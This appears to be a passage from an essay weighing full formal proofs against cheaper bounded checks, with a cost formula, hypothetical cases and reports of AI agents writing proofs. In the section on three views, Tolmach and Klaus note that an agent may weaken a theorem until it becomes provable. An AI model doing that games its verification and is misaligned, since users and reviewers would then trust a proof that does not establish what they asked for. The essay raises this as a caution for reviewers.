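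A bounded check can find a bug quickly. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a network protocol, random testing ran a function that calculates how much data fits into a packet 16.8 million times over more than ten minutes and found no failure. A bounded check with Kani found one in 20 seconds. The failure occurred only near the boundary where the packet's length field grows from one byte to two.

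### seL4 and the falling cost of full proofs

The usual example of how much work a full proof takes is seL4, the small operating-system kernel. Zhang et al. (2026), who apply language models to its proofs, cite about 20 person-years of proof effort. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and code. The group estimates that repeating the work would take less than 10 person-years, because much of the original effort went into research, tools and libraries.

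microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 team, gives a cost of under $400 per line of code, excluding the one-off investment in tools. The team had an obvious interest in showing that verification is affordable, but even by its own comparison, the verified kernel cost two to three times as much as a comparable kernel without a proof.

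The proof required more work after the team finished it in 2009. A later redesign of the scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, took nine person-months to prove correct. But the proof also made new results easier to prove. The team needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs can't modify data without permission, because it could work with the short specification and rely on the existing proof to extend the result to the C code.

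AI has sharply cut the human labour of writing proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the project behind the proof-oriented language F*, dates the change to late 2025, when agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translations faithful. The models handled 97% of the statements without help. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 person-years for the whole task.

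Theorem sells verification, and the task suited the models unusually well. A translation is correct if it matches the original, so a program could write all the specifications, but most new software has no original to match.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives a better idea of the savings on new code. AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification, including cryptography and a client for the Matrix messaging network. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. The agents proved functional correctness only for selected cryptographic building blocks, and for everything else they proved only the absence of runtime errors. The prover missed some defects, which known-answer tests, trials with other software or human review had to catch.

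At Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, a proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company now expects such a proof to take less than one. Agents still often need days for a proof, and they can waste those days trying to prove a false statement. When asked directly for a counterexample to the same statement, they often find one immediately. Writing a specification and asking for counterexamples is therefore a sensible first step, and sometimes it may be enough.

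Most of the effort saved is in building the proof. People still have to decide what the program should do and review the assumptions, so these tasks now make up a larger share of the work.

### A formula for the choice

Let *p* be the probability that the code contains a relevant defect, and *L* the loss if that defect remains. A method costs *C* and finds or rules out a share *d* of such defects. The expected total cost of using it is

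C + p × L × (1 − d)

The first term is the cost of the method and the second is the loss it fails to prevent. A full proof has the lower total if

C_full + p × L × (1 − d_full) < C_partial + p × L × (1 − d_partial)

Moving the costs to one side and the losses to the other gives

**p × L × (d_full − d_partial) > C_full − C_partial**

A full proof is worth its extra cost if the additional loss it prevents exceeds that cost. The values of *d* for the partial check and the full proof must refer to the same defects. If wrong results matter as well as memory errors, finding 74% of the memory errors doesn't by itself give a memory-safety check a *d* of 0.74. The full proof's *d* is also below 1, because its specification or trusted base may be wrong.

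### Two hypothetical cases

The first case is an internal tool that combines weekly sales reports and will be used for three months. The second is a C library that parses untrusted image files in a widely used product. All the figures are invented for illustration, except that the parser's d_partial is close to the 74% measured for unit proofs.

| | Internal tool | Parser of hostile input |
|---|---|---|
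| Chance of a relevant defect, p | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Loss, L | $2,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Share caught by a partial check, d_partial | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Share caught by a full proof, d_full | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Cost of a partial check, C_partial | $100 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a full proof, C_full | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| **Extra loss prevented by the full proof** | **$300** | **$200,000** |
| **Extra cost of the full proof** | **$2,900** | **$130,000** |

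For the internal tool, a full proof would cost almost ten times as much as it saves, because the loss from a defect is only $2,000. Even if the tool certainly had a defect and the full proof were perfect, the extra benefit would be $2,000 × 0.7 = $1,400. With the other estimates unchanged, a full proof would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded about $19,300.

A full proof would be the better choice only if its extra cost fell below $300, which is three hours of work at $100 an hour. Agreeing on what the reports should contain could take longer than that. The partial check costs $100 and prevents an expected loss of $180, so it's only just worth having.

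For the parser, the full proof is the better choice, but only while its *d* exceeds the partial check's by more than 0.13. If the team raised some loop bounds and included more source files in the partial check, d_partial could rise to 0.83, the share that unit proofs reached after such changes. The full proof would then prevent only another $120,000 of expected loss, less than its extra cost of $130,000.

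That improvement to the partial check would itself prevent $80,000 of expected loss, probably for much less money. A team should therefore compare a full proof with the best partial check it could reasonably build, not the one it already has.

Two other changes would favour the full proof again. If agents reduced its cost to $60,000, it would easily be worth buying even after the improvement. And if half of the relevant defects were wrong results that a memory-safety check can't detect, d_partial would fall to about 0.4. This could be true of a parser that also decides whether a file's signature is valid.

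The 74% may also be too optimistic for code that has already been randomly tested for years. Such testing removes the defects that are easy to find, and the remaining ones may also be harder for a bounded check to find.

### What the formula leaves out

A successful check can create false confidence and lead people to do less checking of other kinds. At Amazon, the developers agreed that a bug fix with a CBMC proof didn't need a regression test. That saves work if the proof is good, but Priya and colleagues later found mistakes in the same library's specifications, and a test can catch an error that a wrong specification hides. The formula treats *d* as a property of the method alone, so it leaves out the defects that get through because someone dropped a test.

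If a specification serves several purposes, the benefit to a single project shouldn't have to justify all the effort it takes. Chong and colleagues put their specifications into the source code of aws-c-common as C assertions, which also run during ordinary tests. This exposed inconsistent test cases in another Amazon library that uses aws-c-common. Priya and colleagues reused the specifications with two other verification tools. In s2n-quic, the same harness can run as a random test or a Kani proof.

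A specification can help find bugs before there is a proof. In trials by Category Labs, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find a known concurrency bug in C++ code. It found the bug when it was given a formal specification of the function and asked for a counterexample.

The total cost of a proof depends on how often the code changes. If the first proof costs *C₀* and repairing it after each of *n* later changes costs *r*, the total is *C* = *C₀* + *n* × *r*. A proof that looks affordable at release can become the most expensive part of a project that changes every week.

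A company pays for the proof, but its users may suffer most of the damage from a defect. If the company counts only its own losses, it will choose a weaker check than its users would want. The developers of a free library may have no losses of their own.

The formula also uses averages, but an organisation that couldn't survive a $5 million loss may reasonably pay more than the loss's expected value to avoid it.

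### Conditions that favour each method

**A partial check is the better choice when loops are naturally bounded.** For a function like the repaired `decode`, whose unwinding assertions pass, CBMC's bounded proof of memory safety is complete. A full proof would also show that the function produces the right bytes, but an engineer can write that as an assertion and have CBMC check it.

A missing specification is also a reason to prefer a partial check. When people don't agree on the right result, a full proof takes more work and rules out fewer errors. Category Labs proved that transactions can pay their fees, but later found that its design sometimes cancelled transactions unnecessarily, which no stated requirement had ruled out. Runtime checks avoid most of this difficulty, and tests with real users may help more than either proofs or runtime checks.

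**When code or requirements change often, the better method is the one that is easier to repair.** A partial check is usually easier to repair if the requirements keep changing, but a full proof can be very useful if only the code changes. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how AI agents kept optimising the compression program lean-zip and had to restore the proof after every change, while the requirement that decompression must return the original data stayed the same. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, although other libraries were faster still.

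**A full proof is worth more when inputs may be hostile.** Ordinary users may never send the strange file that triggers a defect, but an attacker will look for it. The attacker can also target whatever the partial check left out, such as an input longer than the harness allowed. So a defect that a bounded check misses is more likely to cause harm in a parser than in an internal tool.

**A high loss also favours a full proof**, because the loss multiplies every difference in *d*. But if the likely loss comes from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as a stolen password, a better proof won't reduce it.

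Most programs have some parts that merit a full proof and others for which a partial check is enough, so a team can use both. Philipp's agents proved full correctness for selected cryptographic functions and checked the rest for runtime errors. That division makes sense when most of the risk is in a few functions.

### Three views on cheap proofs

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, think the hard part has moved from proving to specifying and modelling. They argue that an agent can find real bugs by formalising a program, but that this doesn't establish that the program is correct, because the agent may have modelled the code wrongly or weakened the theorem until it was provable. They want mechanical translation from code to model wherever possible, and human review of the specification.

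In the formula, d_full is therefore high only if someone pays for that work, so C_full won't fall as far as the price of proofs suggests. The company sells expertise in specification and modelling, which gives it a commercial reason to stress their importance. Even so, Philipp's escaped defects and the divergence between model and code at Category Labs support the argument.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software". When a test exposes a bug, a person can check the report. A proof is a claim about every execution, and one mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can undermine it. People used to trust projects such as seL4 partly because experts spent years on them and other experts reviewed the results. Agents can now produce verified programs far faster than anyone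 can review them.

Keles also doubts that every kind of software has a single notion of correctness. A database has fairly clear rules, but what counts as correct in a user interface depends on taste and habit. Keles wants people to name the properties they proved and list what the proof relies on. This would help anyone estimating d_full, because the word "verified" alone gives no basis for a number.

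Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, is the most hopeful of the three about what proofs can do for everyday development. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura gives Lean's small kernel as a reason to trust its proofs. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have been proved correct. Lorica's newsletter also reports the argument that proofs act as guardrails, so agents can attempt optimisations that engineers would hesitate to make by hand. On this view, a proof can reduce the work needed for later changes, and lean-zip is good evidence that it sometimes does.

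De Moura is a vice president at Amazon Web Services and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean, so wider use of Lean would benefit both employers. De Moura nevertheless expects engineers to spend more time on specifications and on checking whether they match what people want, which is close to Tolmach and Klaus's position. They disagree mostly about how much a team gains before that work is complete. Lorica advises starting with formal methods to find bugs and adding stronger guarantees as the important properties become clear.
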